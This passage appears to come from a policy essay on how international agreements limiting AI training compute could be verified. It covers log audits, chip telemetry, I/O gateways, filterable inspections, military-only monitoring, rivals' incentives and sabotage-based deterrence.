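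A log can also be accurate but incomplete. Suppose the 32,000 chips run at 50% of their top speed instead of 40%. They finish the declared run in 72 days, and the company uses the other 18 for something else. That is 2.5 × 10^25 undeclared operations, and after a year of this the company would have completed a secret run of 10^26 operations. Re-running samples would not expose this, because the declared work was real. Inspectors would therefore also have to compare the time and power the chips used with what the declared work should have needed. This comparison is imprecise because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run honestly declared as 10^25 operations may really take 1.5 × 10^25.

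If the figures didn't match, inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate the site and eventually demand a shutdown, which is easy to verify. They would have to act quickly, because, as Daley notes, inspectors who discover a prohibited run only after the company has trained and copied the model can report it but are too late to warn anyone. Inspectors who checked the logs every three months could miss a 90-day run until it was over.

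### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups the possible checks into six layers, so that if a cheater defeats one, another may still catch them. The table combines these layers with the time estimates in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Estimated time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
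| Security features inside AI chips | Exactly what each chip did | Researchers have often broken such features, and a rival may have made the chip | At least 2 years |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Data that doesn't fit the declared work | Both sides must trust the taps | 2–5 years |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-runs | Work missing from the log | Readings are imprecise | 1–5 years |
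| Whistleblowers | Any kind of violation | Staff may be loyal or afraid | Under 1 year |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | People can lie | Under 1 year |
| Spies, satellites and other intelligence | Hidden sites and projects | Hard to prove to other countries | Under 1 year |

These estimates date from late 2024. The researchers had low confidence in most of them, and assumed that governments would be as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments have since shown far less determination. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most, such as a meter inside each chip that counts operations, were the least developed. Leading chip companies might need 18 months to four years to develop such a meter, and it might take another four years for enough chips to have one.

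The verification layers that rely on people need the least preparation, and they work better against large projects than small ones. If 300 people knew about a secret run and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them did would be 95%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. In a country that punished whistleblowers' families, both figures could be close to zero.

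Training a model takes roughly three times as many operations per example as running it, so the chips use power and memory differently. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether software could recognise training from readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power and temperature, without seeing any code or data. On machines with up to eight chips, the software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. On the hardest jobs, including training that the researchers had disguised as other work, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

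A run on 32,000 chips would give the software far more chances to detect it, but a disguise that worked on one chip would probably work on the rest. False alarms would also be a problem. If the software wrongly flagged 2% of innocent jobs, a data centre that ran 5,000 of them a day would produce 100 false alarms. The method also assumes that a state can't tamper with the readings from its own chips, and preventing that would require more secure hardware.

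*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The gateway would hash all the data passing through and send inspectors only the hashes. Inspectors could later choose some hashes at random and require the company to take the original data to a secure facility for checking. The researchers calculate that if 0.1% of records were misreported, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting it.

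The gateway would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out of the building unnoticed, but it wouldn't prevent the training itself. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a disk. The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, because a splitter in the optical cable would let the company see everything the inspectors received. Nobody has built the gateway yet. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

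In a cruder method that could be ready sooner, inspectors would require a data centre to divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chatbot answering questions needs only a few well-connected chips. The groups could therefore still serve customers but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the method could be ready in under a year, since it needs only networking equipment, cameras and visits. It might interfere with permitted services that handle images or video, and better methods of training over slow connections could defeat it.

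### What the monitoring would miss

Suppose, for illustration, that a small vision model that finds tanks in thermal images takes 10^20 operations to train. One chip could train it in about three days. A group of 128 chips that inspectors had cut off from large training runs could train about 4,000 such models in 90 days.

None of the six verification layers would be likely to detect a project that a handful of engineers could run in an office on one chip, which uses about as much power as a small heater. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Lowering the threshold to 10^20 operations would require inspectors to monitor universities, hospitals and perhaps people's gaming computers.

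Armies also use large models. Monitoring could detect the training of these models, but not their later use to choose targets. An army could also download and adapt a large model that someone else had trained. If the adaptation took 10^22 operations, 32 chips could finish it in nine days.

The threshold will also cover less over time as training becomes more efficient. If better methods halved the necessary computation every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 3 × 10^24 in five years, which 1,000 chips could perform in 90 days. Those chips would use about one megawatt, far less than satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the threshold fell, the search for hidden chips would fail before other parts of the system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats monitoring mainly as a way to understand the newest models and prepare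 defences before others can build similar models, which is a more realistic aim than a permanent limit.

### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley worries that the transparency–security trade-off and political disputes over how much doubt is acceptable, both old problems in arms control, will make each other worse. In the feedback loop he describes, a government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

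Suppose country A reports how many hours its laboratories use their chips each day. Country B combines the reports with satellite images and job advertisements to work out when A's best laboratory starts new projects and how often its chips break down. A then insists on reporting only monthly national totals, rounded to the nearest 10% of its capacity. If A has 640,000 chips, the rounding could hide the work of 32,000, enough for a full undeclared training run. Politicians in B who never liked the agreement now say they will support it only if inspectors can enter the laboratories, which A refuses to allow.

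Suppose state A reports its computing use to state B to show that it is complying with a limit. Better AI software could help B find a hidden training run in less data, but it would also extract more secrets from the same data. B could store A's reports and analyse them again in ten years, so A has to guess what future software might find.

The loop is a prediction, and governments can interrupt it. In the INF talks, American officials dropped their demand for inspections at any time and place once they realised they would have to accept the same inspections at home. A country with valuable AI laboratories of its own has a similar reason to limit the inspections it demands.

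Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Inspectors would receive evidence of compliance separated from other information, and the inspected country could check what they had collected, kept and passed on.

This could work well for re-running samples. If the trusted cluster released only "pass" or "fail", 3,200 checks would release 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, so inspectors couldn't steal it this way. They could still learn a lot from a well-chosen question, such as whether the training data included sonar recordings, so the two countries would have to agree on the tests in advance. But that would help a cheat prepare for them. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed would also let the inspected side see what inspectors received, as Daley wants.

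The information from counting chips is harder to filter, because inspectors need to know how many chips there are and where. A complete list of chips would show how much computing power a country could mobilise in a war and where an enemy could attack it. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Daley concedes that no filter can control what a rival learns from its own spies and satellites.

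Filtering also leaves a political problem, because the less inspectors see, the easier it is for an opponent to argue that they are missing something. Each side would also have to trust that the other hadn't hidden a flaw in the filter. Daley proposes agreeing beforehand on the kinds of cheating the system must catch and having independent teams try them. An opponent who thought of a new way to cheat would then face pressure to show that it worked.

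The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades on comparable work, but AI changes too quickly to allow that much time. American and Chinese researchers could begin with short trials under the dialogue their governments agreed to in 2026. Daley expects his remedies to slow the loop without stopping it. That seems right, because they reduce the fear of spying more than the incentive to exploit doubt.

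### Monitoring only military computing

Fujimoto and Benz propose a narrower system that would monitor computing power only in military AI. It would avoid slowing civilian research or exposing commercial secrets. They also hypothesize that computing power is more closely related to risk in military systems than in AI generally, but leave this for researchers to test.

For some systems, needing more computation may go with being more dangerous. A model that plans a whole campaign probably needs more computation than one that predicts engine failures, and could do more damage. But a model that finds targets for a drone might need a millionth of the computation of one that summarises documents for an army, so a limit on military computing would restrict the document model first.

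A state could also evade the limit by relabelling military work as civilian. Suppose country A lets inspectors monitor its defence ministry's 20,000 chips, while a state-owned telephone company has 200,000 chips that nobody monitors. The ministry asks the company to train a model that finds vehicles in satellite images, and the company calls the work traffic research. An officer then collects the finished model on a disk. The ministry's chips only run the model, so inspectors find no violation in their records.

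A state might not have to lie about its computing to acquire military AI. A company can train a general model for ordinary customers and later sell it to the military, as Anthropic did with Claude. Nearly all the computation then takes place before the model has a military use.

To close this gap, states could require their armies to use only models with verified training records. But inspectors would then need access to civilian data centres, which the proposal was meant to avoid. They would also have to find out which models the army actually used, which is as hard as checking the software in a drone. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that civilian and military AI are difficult to tell apart.

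Military data centres are the ones governments least want to open to inspection. Disclosing their computing power is more promising as a confidence-building measure. If two rivals each disclosed the computing power at a few named military sites, they would learn something about each other's plans without needing any company's consent, though neither could treat the figures as a limit on what the other was doing.

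### Whether rivals would want it

The country that is ahead in AI may have little reason to warn its rival. Suppose country A leads and plans a training run that it thinks has a 5% chance of giving it a lasting advantage, worth 100 to A, provided country B doesn't find out in time to respond. Secrecy is then worth 5. If advance notice of B's runs is worth 10, because A can spend less on preparing for surprises, A should accept an agreement to exchange notice. If A thinks the chance is 20%, secrecy is worth 20 and A should refuse. Daley accepts this and says monitoring cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

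One reply is that leads in AI have not lasted long. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that was good enough to replace American ones for many tasks and cost far less. The leader could also get something in return. If Washington could check how Chinese companies used American chips, it might allow more exports, and American companies would earn more. But if leaders came to believe that AI could rapidly improve itself, they would value secrecy more, and an agreement would be harder to reach just as the risks grew.

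In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the idea of counting and capping AI as if it were a weapon. They point out that the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign, with no change an inspector could see. (They say Claude largely wrote this part of the article.) They also expect China to cheat while the American legal system holds American companies to the rules. They would prefer the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, and they cite estimates that this advantage could last five to ten years.

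Dodge and Hochberg are right that counting chips doesn't show what anyone does with a model, but an agreement to declare large training runs doesn't require inspectors to know that. Their policy also depends on tracking chips, without China's cooperation, and they describe how poorly such tracking works now. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

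Still, export controls can tolerate more leakage than an agreement can. The controls may still have slowed China's AI industry overall even if smugglers bring in 32,000 chips, but if inspectors overlook that many, one side can carry out the kind of run the agreement was supposed to reveal. But export controls will matter less once China can make enough advanced chips itself, and by then inspectors would have missed the chance to count those chips as they left the factory. Ansari warns that hardware monitoring depends on the same temporary concentration of chipmaking in a few companies.

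Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose deterring states with the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack without suffering a devastating reply. As Fujimoto and Benz summarise the proposal, a state that bid aggressively to dominate AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could be a cyberattack or, at the extreme, a missile strike on a data centre. The proposal would require no treaty, and it would give even the state leading in AI a reason to hold back.

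One important weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that nuclear retaliation follows an attack that has already happened, while a saboteur has to act before the rival finishes, based on a guess about what a training run is for. If state B watched 50 harmless runs a year in state A and misjudged 2% of them, it would have a reason to attack about one harmless project every year. B would also have to hurry, because destroying a data centre achieves little once A has copied the finished model elsewhere. A would then have reason to hurry and to hide its work, and these pressures would weaken crisis stability.

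Declaring large runs could prevent some of these mistakes, because B could see which runs were ordinary commercial projects. But B would also learn from the declarations where to strike, so a government that expected sabotage would have a strong reason to leave its most important data centre off the list.
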